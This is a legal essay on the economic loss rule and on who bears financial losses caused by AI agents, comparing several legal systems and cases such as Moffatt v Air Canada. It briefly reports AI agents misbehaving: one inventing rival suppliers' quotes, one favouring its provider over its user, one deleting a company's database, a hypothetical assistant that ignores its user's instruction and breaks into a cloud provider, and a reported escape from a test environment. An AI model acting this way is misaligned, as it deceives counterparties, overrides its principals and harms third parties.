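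English law is close to the broad form. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a metal factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover £1,767 for four more batches that it had no power to melt, because that loss did not follow from damage to its property. In *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1990), a council had approved a faulty design for a house's foundations, and the owner had to sell the house for £35,000 less than its value without the defect. The House of Lords, then the highest court, treated his loss as purely economic and rejected his claim against the council.

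English law makes an exception where the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant. This exception can apply even if the two have a contract, so England has no separate narrow form of the rule.

Singapore's courts have no special rule for economic loss. In *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science and Technology Agency* (2007), the Court of Appeal adopted a single test for a duty of care, whatever the type of loss. Courts consider whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were close enough in the legal sense, and whether policy reasons weigh against a duty. The claimant, a contractor that said an official had undervalued its work, still lost the case.

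Section 823(1) of Germany's Civil Code makes people liable if they intentionally or negligently injure someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or another similar right. The list does not include money as such, so a person who has only lost money needs a different basis for the claim, such as a contract, a breach of a law meant to protect people like them, or deliberate harm contrary to good morals.

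France instead has a general clause, article 1240 of its Civil Code, which requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another to compensate for it. Article 1241 extends this to negligence. The clause does not distinguish between types of damage, so French courts limit claims in other ways, mainly by requiring that the loss be certain and a direct result of the fault. They also restrict the parties to a contract to contract claims against each other, much as the narrow form does. But a third party who loses money because someone else breached a contract can sue in tort, which American courts often do not allow.

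### The claims over the 4,000 units

In the example of the retailer's 4,000 units, either the retailer or the seller initially bears the $64,800 loss, and the other buyer loses $5,000. If they sue in negligence, the two forms of the rule lead to different results.

| Negligence claim | Broad form | Narrow form |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer against the provider of its agent | Blocked | Blocked |
| Seller against the retailer, if the contract does not bind the retailer | Blocked | Blocked |
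| Retailer against a separate model developer | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Seller against the provider | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Other buyer against the retailer or the provider | Blocked | Not blocked |

The retailer has a contract with the provider, so its best hope is to sue for breach of that contract, if the terms allow it. The seller's tort claim against the retailer fails even if they never had a binding deal, because the narrow form of the rule also covers careless negotiation. Farnsworth's example is *Hoffman v Red Owl Stores* (1965), in which a grocery chain led a man to expect a franchise and he took expensive steps to prepare for it. Farnsworth thinks any such claim belongs to contract law or to the law on returning unjust gains.

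Even the claims that the narrow form of the rule does not block are weak. A retailer that sues the model developer is like someone who buys a house from its previous owner and finds a defect. Farnsworth would not let that buyer sue the builder in tort, because the builder did not do the work for later buyers to rely on, and the buyer could have asked the previous owner for a warranty. The retailer has the same difficulty suing the developer, unless the developer encouraged retailers to rely on its agent's orders.

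The other buyer's claim is the least settled. Section 3 does not apply because the buyer has no contract with the retailer or the provider, and section 7 does not apply because the order caused no injury or property damage. Farnsworth would have a court weigh the reasons for and against liability directly. But he discusses a comparable case, in which one subcontractor's mistakes make another's work more expensive, and the Restatement allows no claim there. A California court would probably reject the buyer's claim too, since nobody meant the retailer's order to benefit the other buyer.

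In Germany, the other buyer's claim would fail because the buyer lost only money. In France, the buyer could bring a claim, but it would have to prove that the retailer or the provider was at fault and that the $5,000 loss was a direct result. A court might decide that the loss was too indirect because it came from the seller running out of stock.

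## Why does tort law refuse to compensate purely financial losses?

In the retailer example, the other buyer did nothing wrong, lost $5,000 through somebody else's mistake and will probably recover none of it. Losing one's savings, as victims of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud did, can be far worse than a minor injury, so Farnsworth calls it "mostly nonsense" to explain the rule by saying that money matters less than people's bodies and belongings. Gómez and Ruiz (2002), in *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort*, compare two workers who each lose a month's wages, one because a careless person injured them and the other because a careless person destroyed their workplace. Usually only the injured worker can recover the lost wages.

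A better justification has to show why tort law is the wrong tool for these losses, or why imposing liability for them would do harm. Courts mainly reason that people can deal with the risk by contract and that liability could otherwise be unlimited. Economists add that many of these losses are matched by gains to someone else.

### Leaving the risk to contracts

A financial loss usually comes from a deal that somebody chose to make, whereas most accidents strike at random. Farnsworth points out that a buyer can prepare for such a loss by asking for a guarantee, taking out insurance, investigating the goods or walking away. Money can also make up for a financial loss almost completely, which it cannot do for a lost leg. A buyer may therefore sensibly choose to pay a lower price and buy its own insurance rather than have the seller guarantee everything.

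Suppose a provider offers the retailer two versions of its purchasing agent. One costs $1,000 a month, and the provider accepts no responsibility for wrong orders. The other costs $1,500, and the provider covers losses from wrong orders. The retailer takes the cheaper version and pays someone the difference to check large orders. If the retailer could still sue in negligence for its $64,800 loss, it would get the protection it had declined to buy. The provider would soon have to charge everyone the higher price.

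This is persuasive for two businesses that bargain over the terms, but much less so for a shopper who taps "agree" without reading them. A provider that owes less can charge the shopper less, but competition keeps terms fair only if enough customers compare them. Gómez and Ruiz think it almost unimaginable that an electricity or telephone customer could get a standard contract adjusted to their own likely losses, and someone who pays $20 a month for a shopping agent is in the same position.

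Farnsworth explains the exception for clients who sue professionals, such as lawyers, partly by saying that a client can seldom negotiate effectively with an expert. That is true of the shopper too. But he also relies on these professions' licences and codes of conduct, which suggest that the public does not want to leave their standard of care to a contract. A company needs no professional licence to supply a shopping agent, so the exception as it stands probably would not help the shopper.

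The speed of agents weakens the contract argument less than one might expect. An agent can agree to a deal in under a second, which leaves its deployer no time to consider the risks. But the deployer could have settled how much the agent may spend and who pays for its mistakes earlier, when it signed its contract with the provider. Speed matters more between the buyer and seller. For example, the seller's terms may include a waiver that nobody at the buyer's firm has seen.

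An agent could also make contracts work better, because it can easily read forty pages of terms, which few shoppers do. But it might not act sensibly on what it read, since the agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market readily took the first offer.

The contract argument is weakest against the other buyer, who had no contract with anyone involved. Farnsworth replies that people in this position often have other protection, such as business interruption insurance. They may also have a contract with someone nearer the accident. For example, a buyer who had reserved the 500 units in advance could claim from the seller for failing to deliver them, though a buyer who turned up that morning without a reservation could not.

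### Liability without a limit

Cardozo (1931), then chief judge of New York's highest court, gave the best-known statement of the second reason in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*. In February 1924, the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet for Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. It showed a net worth of just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added more than $700,000 of invented sales to the books, and the accountants had not checked them.

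Touche supplied 32 certified copies. It knew Stern would show them to banks and other lenders, but not which ones. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on one copy when it lent Stern money, and Stern went bankrupt the following January. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.32.

Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit careless, but he rejected the negligence claim because allowing it could expose accountants who made a slip to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted *Glanzer v Shepard* (1922), in which public weighers certified the wrong weight for some beans, gave the buyer a copy, and had to compensate the buyer for overpaying. The purpose of the weighers' work was to inform that one buyer, whereas Touche's audit was mainly for Stern's own use. Touche still owed every lender a duty not to commit fraud.

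Touche could easily have foreseen that some lender would rely on its work, so foreseeability alone does not limit liability much. Farnsworth describes a firm that carelessly fails to deliver goods to a wholesaler, which then can't supply a retailer, which in turn can't supply its customers. All of them may lose money, and the firm could have foreseen every loss. In the 4,000-unit example, the seller that supplied the other buyer now has 500 fewer units, so its next customer may have to pay more elsewhere, and so on. Farnsworth doubts that lawsuits over all these losses would improve safety enough to justify their cost, and he thinks the threat of being sued might make some firms give up useful activities.

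Gómez and Ruiz find this fear exaggerated. Courts now handle claims from hundreds of people over defective products or financial fraud, and many cases of pure economic loss involve only one possible claimant. Bussani and colleagues accept that the cost of handling claims is a reason to limit them, but they reject the objection that a small mistake might lead to enormous liability. They argue that if the mistake caused that much harm, lower liability would give people too little reason to avoid it.

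Another argument for refusing compensation is that victims can more easily buy the right amount of insurance. A shop, for example, knows better than a stranger what a day without customers would cost it. Gómez and Ruiz reply that this argument should be decisive only where liability would not make anyone more careful.

AI agents complicate the insurance argument because many deployers may use the same model. Suppose 1,000 retailers use one purchasing agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $64,800 mistake. The total expected loss is $648,000 a year. If the mistakes are independent, about ten retailers lose money in a typical year, and an insurer can pay them out of the premiums. If a single fault in the model affects every retailer at once, most years have no losses, but the insurer owes $64.8 million in the year the fault occurs. An insurer that expects this will charge more or refuse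 coverage.

This makes it harder for victims to protect themselves, but it also makes the provider's possible liability as sudden and as large as anything Cardozo feared. But Cardozo was worried about an unknown class of claimants, and the provider knows its 1,000 customers and can cap the size of the orders each places through the agent. Its liability to them might ruin it, but it would not be indeterminate. Cardozo's reason is much stronger against claims by strangers who would have bought the same goods, because the provider does not know who they are.

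Agents that reorder and change prices automatically could also spread a shortage through several markets before any person notices. But their logs could show who missed out, which a marketplace's sales records cannot. For example, a log might record that an agent tried to buy 500 units at $48, found none, and paid $58 elsewhere ten minutes later.

A firm could abuse the logs by having its software send thousands of enquiries it never meant to follow up, then claiming for each one. Gómez and Ruiz see a similar problem when a telephone line fails, because it is hard to tell customers who wanted to make a call from those who only say so afterwards. A court could reduce the problem by compensating only buyers who had completed a replacement purchase, though it would still have to decide how far along the chain to extend compensation.

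### Losses that are someone else's gain

If a careless driver destroys a bridge, a restaurant on the far side may lose its customers to other restaurants, whose owners then earn more. The first owner has suffered a private loss, but society has lost little apart from the bridge and the extra value customers placed on eating at their usual restaurant. Gómez and Ruiz trace this explanation of the economic loss rule to a 1982 article by William Bishop. In *The Economic Loss Problem*, Rizzo (1982) considered the article important but so heavily qualified that its main argument could be unclear. Later economists mostly used a simple version of the argument.

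The $5,000 loss shows how that version works. Suppose each unit would have cost the first seller $40 to supply and costs the second seller $44, perhaps because the second seller's warehouse is further away. The first seller would have made $8 per unit at the old price of $48, while the second makes $14 at $58.

| | Per unit | 500 units |
|---|---|---|
| Extra price that the other buyer pays | $10 | $5,000 |
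| Extra cost of supplying the goods (social loss) | $4 | $2,000 |
| Extra profit from supplying this buyer (transfer) | $6 | $3,000 |

The $2,000 pays for fuel, labour and other resources that the mistake used up, while the $3,000 moved from the buyer to a seller. The calculation covers only this one buyer's supply. It leaves out the retailer's surplus, which also benefits anyone who buys a $48 unit for $30.

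Suppose, leaving aside the retailer's own loss, that a check costing $3,000 would have prevented the order. A retailer liable to the buyer for $5,000 would spend $3,000 on the check, even though it would save society only $2,000. Economists say that liability for transfers deters too much because it encourages this kind of spending.

In theory, the retailer should pay the buyer $5,000 and collect the $3,000 gain from the second seller, for a net cost of $2,000. Bussani and colleagues describe such a system as an ideal. But tort law makes people pay for harm and rarely rewards them for accidental benefits, so Dari Mattiacci's *The Economics Of Pure Economic Loss And The Internalisation Of Multiple Externalities* treats the problem as a choice between second-best solutions. By a rough measure, refusing the claim is the smaller mistake here, because the retailer would pay $2,000 too little with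 no liability and $3,000 too much with full liability.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a real cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Schäfer (2005), in *Core of Pure Economic Loss*, argue that economists had left out two things:

- **Idle resources.** If the buyer's factory stands still for a day while it looks for the goods, its workers and machines produce nothing, and no competitor's profit brings that time back.
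- **Spare capacity.** The second seller could supply 500 units at short notice only because it had extra stock, and storing that stock costs money. Dari-Mattiacci and Schäfer treat spare capacity as a precaution, because it reduces the harm when something goes wrong.

Suppose $2 of the second seller's extra $6 per unit covers the cost of keeping the reserve. The social loss rises to $3,000 and the transfer falls to $2,000, so full liability becomes the smaller mistake. This argument is convincing if the seller keeps stock for emergencies, but less so if the stock was left over from a bad month. Dari-Mattiacci and Schäfer conclude that most cases of pure economic loss involve a social loss. They would also compensate some pure transfers, since the victim may already have paid for protection against them.

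A court would struggle to do these sums because, as Gómez and Ruiz point out, it would need to know whether customers went elsewhere or merely waited, what the replacement goods cost to produce and how similar they were. They also note that the same problem arises after property damage. If a fire closes a shop, its customers go next door, yet the shop can normally recover its lost profits from whoever carelessly started the fire. The transfer argument therefore cannot by itself explain why the law treats lost profits differently when property is damaged.

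Courts have not relied on the argument when refusing claims, according to Farnsworth, and the Restatement gives it little weight. One objection is that judges also care about unjust transfers, and the other buyer has lost $5,000 whether or not a seller somewhere has gained.

### The Exxon Valdez claims

In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. In *Recovery for Economic Loss Following the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, Goldberg (1994) counted more than 30,000 claims in over 200 lawsuits. The claimants included fishermen, cannery workers, tour boat operators and even motorists in California who had paid more for petrol.

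Much of what the motorists overpaid presumably went to whoever sold the petrol, as the $3,000 did in the 500-unit example, while a tour boat with no passengers is an idle resource. The rule from *Robins Dry Dock*, the case about the damaged propeller, does not depend on this difference. According to ELR's *In re Exxon Valdez*, a summary of one of the rulings, the court applied the rule to every tort claim except those based on strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence. After earlier spills, courts had made an exception for commercial fishermen.

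According to Gómez and Ruiz, who were not persuaded, Goldberg's article defended a simple rule of refusing claims for financial loss when the claimant suffered no direct harm. He accepted that lost profits after property damage can also be transfers, but thought that transfers tend to make up a larger share of the losses when there is no direct harm. Refusing claims without direct harm would then be right more often than not, and courts could avoid measuring each loss.

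He also thought that people who cannot claim have a reason to prepare for trouble and to limit their losses afterwards. The other buyer, for instance, will look harder for a price below $58 if nobody will refund the difference. But people can also spend too much protecting themselves. If 200 buyers each spend $100 a year on extra stock because of mistakes that a $3,000 check would prevent, they waste $17,000. Bishop recognised this possibility too, though Gómez and Ruiz doubt that courts could identify the cases where it matters.

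The rule is simple but can produce odd results. *Economic Loss, Punitive Damages, and the Exxon Valdez Litigation* describes how tens of thousands of victims received nothing, while a relatively small group won both compensation and punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

### Do European courts follow the economists?

Bussani and colleagues believe European judges reach roughly the results economists would recommend, though the judges give other reasons. They compared 13 legal systems, counting England and Scotland separately.

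| Who claims for a purely financial loss | Allowed | Unsettled | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer of a utility, after someone cuts its cable | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| A sports club, after someone injures its star player | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Someone who has to bear the property owner's loss under a contract | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| A business that depends on a market or road that someone's carelessness has closed | 1 | 3 | 9 |
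| A person harmed by a lawyer's or notary's careless work for someone else | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| An investor who relied on a careless audit | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Their theory fits several of these results. A star player can demand a salary close to his full value to the club, so compensating both him and the club would count much of the same loss twice. Traders who lose a day at a closed market can often sell elsewhere, or their competitors sell instead. Many investors use audits without paying for them. If they could all sue, accountants would charge their clients more, and the clients would order fewer audits.

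The first two rows support the theory less well than Bussani and colleagues suggest. They write that a very large majority of systems refuse the club's claim but allow the cable claim. But their table shows that only six of the 13 allow the cable claim, and only Belgium, Greece and the Netherlands clearly treat the two situations differently. Seven systems refuse both claims, as one would also expect if judges simply disliked claims for financial loss.

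The other buyer's loss is most like a trader's loss when a market is closed, because nobody has damaged any private property. Only France clearly allows the trader's claim.

### Transfers between agents

The transfer argument mainly concerns people who have no contract with each other, so it does not depend on anyone having read any terms. Faster markets could strengthen it. If the other buyer's agent can search hundreds of sellers and find the goods at $49, the loss falls from $5,000 to $500, leaving little to compensate.

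A fault in a widely used model could cause real waste. If 1,000 retailers order ten times too much on the same morning, other buyers may find no spare stock anywhere. Some factories may stop for lack of parts, while others make and ship goods that nobody wants. Since much of the resulting loss would not be somebody else's gain, the transfer argument would give a court little reason to refuse compensation. The court would have to justify a refusal by the number of claims and the difficulty of handling them. That case for limiting liability would be at its strongest here, because so many people would be affected.

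The transfer argument is also weak when the deployer itself gains. An agent that invents a rival supplier's quote to get a lower price moves money from the supplier to its own deployer. If a person did this, the supplier could claim in every legal system that Bussani and colleagues studied, because they all compensate intentional financial harm. Bussani and colleagues explain that people could otherwise freely take money from each other, and would waste effort on doing so and on guarding against it. Similar waste could result if deployers could keep the profits from lies they never asked their agents to tell.

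## When can someone recover in tort for an agent's mistake anyway?

Courts sometimes award compensation in tort for purely financial losses. In *LAN/STV*, the Supreme Court of Texas explained that, under the Restatement, a duty to avoid causing such a loss may exist where the usual reasons against it are weak or absent. For example, a company that gives one customer information to act on does not risk claims from an unlimited number of people. The main exceptions cover careless statements, services performed for another person to rely on, professional work, fraud and disloyalty.

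### Careless statements

England's leading case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference. The client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords decided that a bank could owe a duty of care if it assumed responsibility for what it said. The agency still lost the case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

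American law calls this kind of claim negligent misrepresentation, and section 5 of the Restatement covers it. IRMI's *The Exception Is Swallowing the Rule* reproduces the previous Restatement's version, under which a claimant must show that:

- the defendant supplied the information in the course of business, or in a transaction in which it had a financial interest;
- the information was false, and the defendant supplied it to guide others in their business dealings;
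- the defendant did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it; and
- the claimant justifiably relied on it and lost money as a result.

The claimant must also belong to the limited group that the defendant meant to guide. Suppose a retailer wants a loan and pays a warehouse company to tell the lender how much stock it holds. The warehouse company's AI agent reports 4,000 units when there are only 400. The lender relies on the report and loses its money when the retailer goes bankrupt. If the warehouse company was careless, the lender has a good claim because the report was meant to inform that lender, but an investor who comes across the report a year later does not.

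An agent that publishes false information to the public is therefore less likely to make its deployer liable than one that answers a single customer's question. *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* (2011) discusses losses that followed when Google's search engine put the wrong date on a news story. People had been careless, but nobody was legally liable, because the law protects suppliers of information from claims of indeterminate size.

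### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known case about a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

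Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

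Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Rivers gave the combined price of the tickets as $1,630.36, but his figures add up to $1,640.36, so the award was $10 too low.

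The case is famous but has limited authority. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers did not need to decide how much testing would have been enough. A wrong answer does not by itself prove negligence, and a company that had tested its agent and connected it to the current fare rules would have a better defence.

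Moffatt's negligence claim might also fail in an American state that applies the narrow form of the economic loss rule, because Moffatt and Air Canada had a contract and the chatbot gave its answer while they were making it. Moffatt would then have to argue that the refund was part of the contract, or use a consumer protection statute.

### How England would treat a similar claim

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a Legal Statement on how English law deals with unintended harm caused by AI. The statement does not bind the courts, but Whittaker, who was a member of the Taskforce's expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited its earlier statements on other technologies.

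The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies that supply and use AI. Without a contract, a person who has only lost money can recover only if they had a special relationship with the defendant, who assumed responsibility towards them. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* gives the draft's example of financial harm, in which an AI system wrongly predicts a commodity's price and a company makes a bad trade. The draft's two important categories of claim concerned professionals' use of AI and false statements by chatbots. The final version kept most of the draft's positions, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

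To recover for a false statement, the claimant must also show that a person or company made it, or that the agent made it on their behalf. No English court has decided when an AI system's statement meets this test. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks a court will probably treat a chatbot's words as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. That describes Air Canada's chatbot well. The company that built the underlying model is unlikely to count as having made the statement. A business that clearly labels the output as unchecked may also not count as having made it, though such a label would be odd on an agent whose job is to quote prices.

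The business does not need to know which customer is asking. HSF Kramer notes that a business may owe a duty to a group, such as visitors to its website, without knowing exactly what the chatbot told each of them. But it generally has to know that people are likely to act on the information for a particular purpose. That condition is easier to meet with a shop's sales agent than with a general-purpose chatbot.

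### Services and professional work

Section 6 of the Restatement applies similar reasoning to services. As Farnsworth describes the test, the defendant must have acted to give the claimant something to rely on, and the claimant must have reasonably relied on it. The public weighers who gave a buyer the wrong weight for some beans met this test. An inspection firm might also meet it if a seller pays the firm to confirm to the buyer that a shipment is complete, and the firm's AI agent approves a half-empty container.

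The test does not help much with the order for 4,000 units. The provider supplied its purchasing agent to serve the retailer, so the seller would struggle to show that the provider meant sellers to rely on it. The seller would have a stronger case if the provider had advertised to sellers that it verified every order. The other buyer, who paid $5,000 more elsewhere, did not rely on anything the retailer or the provider did.

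English law more readily allows tort claims by people who have a contract with the defendant. In *Henderson v Merrett* (1994), investors in the Lloyd's insurance market sued the firms that had carelessly managed their underwriting. The House of Lords held that the firms had assumed responsibility to the investors, and that those with a contract could sue in either contract or tort. A business whose purchasing agent comes with a managed service might make a similar argument, unless its contract rules this out.

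American law gives that choice mainly to the clients of professionals, under section 4 of the Restatement. For example, an accountant may use an agent to file a client's tax return. If the agent files it late and the client pays a penalty, the client can sue the accountant for careless work.

The UK Taskforce would expect professionals to investigate an AI system before using it for clients, understand broadly how it works, test it for the task and oversee its output. Some of this is difficult because even a careful accountant cannot predict everything an agent will do. Depending on the case, a court may accept that a client can expect only so much checking, or it may decide that the accountant should not have used AI at all. The Taskforce also said that a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

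### Fraud and disloyalty

**Fraud** falls outside the economic loss rule, but it is harder to prove than carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and intended the claimant to act on it. The claimant must also have relied on the statement and lost money.

An agent can easily produce the false statement, as Claude Opus 5 did when it invented rival suppliers' quotes in the vending simulation. In the Taskforce's view, English law also requires the claimant to find a human who knew about the falsehood or was reckless about it. According to A&O Shearman, nobody needs to have read the particular message, but people must have been sufficiently involved in the agent's objectives, its settings or how the business used it.

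A deployer that never reads its agent's messages is therefore hard to sue for fraud. If the deployer reads them in March, finds invented quotes and leaves the agent running, a supplier who receives another invented quote in April has a much stronger case. The rule could discourage deployers from reading the messages. A court could treat a deliberate decision not to check as recklessness, especially if the deployer had reason to suspect that its agent lied.

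A **fiduciary**, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must put another person's interests before their own. A claim for breach of fiduciary duty requires a fiduciary relationship, disloyal conduct and a resulting loss or improper gain. Software cannot owe duties, and a company that supplies software does not normally become its customers' fiduciary. The claim would therefore normally fail even against the provider of the shopping agent that picked the more expensive offer to suit its provider, although that conduct looks disloyal.

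An English case leaves some room to argue that a provider owes its users fiduciary duties. In *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), the owner of some cryptocurrency said that thieves had taken the means of accessing it, and sued the developers of the currency's software. The Court of Appeal decided only that the claim deserved a trial, because the developers controlled and actively updated the software and so arguably owed fiduciary duties to owners. A provider whose agent chooses purchases and spends a user's money may have more control over that user's interests, but most users of a shopping app probably don't think of the provider as their trustee.

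### Is deleted data damaged property?

A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database. PocketOS would have a stronger tort claim if a court treated the data as its property and the deletion as damage to that property, because its loss would then not be purely economic.

Courts disagree about whether data counts as physical property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a company could not keep a publisher's database as security for unpaid fees, because a database is not a physical thing that anyone can possess. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 allows English courts to recognise some digital things as property even though they are not physical, but does not specify which ones. American courts have mostly considered the question in insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona decided that "physical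 damage" included the loss of a computer's programming, but in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property.

A claimant could instead argue that deleting data physically alters the disk that holds it. That argument is of little use to a company that rents its storage, because the disk belongs to the hosting company. A traveller who lost a car booking owned neither the disk nor the database, so section 7 of the Restatement rules out their claim.

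### Why nobody is vicariously liable for an AI

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer itself was careful. For example, if a warehouse clerk carelessly gives a lender the wrong stock figure, the lender can sue the warehouse company without showing that its managers did anything wrong.

The UK Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another person's tort, and an AI system cannot commit a tort because it is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable if an employee uses AI carelessly. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that American courts, by contrast, could plausibly extend employers' liability to AI agents that act for designers or users.

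The English position could leave victims worse off when a business replaces staff with software. Suppose the warehouse company replaces its clerk with an agent that makes the same mistake just as often. The lender would then have to show that a person chose, tested or supervised the agent carelessly. This burden matters less if a court treats the agent's report as the company's own statement, as Rivers did with Air Canada's chatbot, but a claimant in negligence still has to prove a lack of care.

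The Taskforce's final statement mentions that a claimant may still recover if the defendant owed them a "non-delegable" duty. Whoever owes such a duty remains liable even if they carefully chose someone else to do the work. Employers owe one to their staff and hospitals owe one to their patients, so a hospital may have to compensate a patient for a faulty AI diagnosis even if it took every reasonable precaution. Both examples involve people's physical safety, so they are not much like a retailer's dealings with its suppliers.

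### How exposed are developers?

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes a retailer that loses millions in sales because its AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand for its best-selling product. The retailer has a contract with the forecasting application's supplier, but perhaps none with the developer of the model inside it.

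The Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses of a general-purpose model. The builder of a tool with one narrow purpose is more exposed to liability, because they can foresee how people will use it and what its errors will cost. The retailer would have a better tort claim against the builder of the forecasting application, but would probably still have to rely on their contract.

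A developer may be more likely to have assumed responsibility if it has issued software updates to reduce risks. This seems to penalize careful developers. A&O Shearman thinks it will do little to discourage updates, because a developer that stops issuing them makes losses more likely and may breach any duty it turns out to owe.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes a much tougher-sounding passage from the statement, in which the Taskforce says that developers or deployers are highly likely to be liable for harm their AI causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A similar point in the draft was about causation, specifically whether an AI system's unexpected behaviour breaks the link between someone's carelessness and the loss. If the quoted passage is also about causation, it stops a developer from using the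 system's autonomy as an excuse but does not create a duty of care. A person who has only lost money still has to show that the developer assumed responsibility towards them.

### An assistant that exceeds its instructions

The Singapore working group applied negligence law to a hypothetical case. Alice tells her personal assistant agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. She later asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs a document that she stores with a cloud company, whose service is down for maintenance. Since Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, the agent breaks into the company's systems. The company suffers more downtime and loses money. The agent also accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

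The example is realistic. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

The cloud company must first establish a **duty of care**. The IMDA group generally agreed that carelessness by those who build and use agents could foreseeably harm such a company. But Singapore's test also requires a close relationship, and a provider that owed a duty to every business its agent might reach would owe one to the whole world. Some members thought the provider's control over the agent might make the relationship close enough. Another possible argument was that people expect providers to keep fixing weaknesses in products they sell at scale.

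If there is a duty, the cloud company must show a **breach**. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts. The provider could have tested whether it did so and added a step for human approval. The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had told the agent to ask first. She could have watched the agent work, but constant supervision would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. All of them may have taken reasonable care, in which case the cloud company recovers nothing in negligence.

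**Foreseeability** matters again when a court decides whether the loss was too remote. Generally, the type of harm must have been foreseeable, but nobody needs to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. For example, a company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent may cause financial losses. A court could still see a break-in as wildly out of proportion to the task of booking a class. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so unexpected behaviour is itself foreseeable. Unless a court also identifies a type of harm, that argument goes too far, because it would make every loss foreseeable and the test would limit nothing.

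The final issue is **proof**. The agent's written reasoning indicates that it knew about Alice's instruction and ignored it. This helps Alice because it suggests that a better-worded instruction might have made no difference. But a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect how it reached a decision. The cloud company may also need access to secret code and training data, and experts to explain them. Some members thought a claimant might find it almost impossible to pinpoint what had gone wrong.

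English courts have ways to reduce this difficulty. According to A&O Shearman, they can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records, and experts can run simulations to see whether a different safeguard would have changed the result. Mishcon de Reya explains that when several parties' breaches combine to cause one harm, it may be enough that the defendant's breach materially contributed to it. The claimant must still show that the defendant owed them a duty, and a court can reduce the damages if the claimant was partly at fault, for example by not stepping in when errors first appeared.

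### Why product liability rarely helps

Under product liability law, someone harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer even if the manufacturer was not negligent. But these laws mainly cover physical injury and damage to belongings.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that they do not use professionally, so a consumer whose agent destroys their family photographs may have a claim. It does not cover pure economic loss, such as the extra $50 a consumer loses when their agent pays $550 for a $500 phone. A company such as PocketOS cannot claim, because the directive only compensates natural persons.

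The United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower. It applies to AI inside a physical product, such as a robot, but probably not to software on its own. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review how the Act treats "pure software". Even if the Act included software, it would not help most people who lose money through a shopping agent, because it covers only death, injury and damage to property. In practice, only consumers can claim for property damage.

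In the United States, *East River* and similar cases exclude purely financial losses from product liability. Singapore's product liability rules apply only in narrow situations, such as when consumer goods do not meet safety standards, and do not cover losses from AI, according to IMDA.

### California's AB 316

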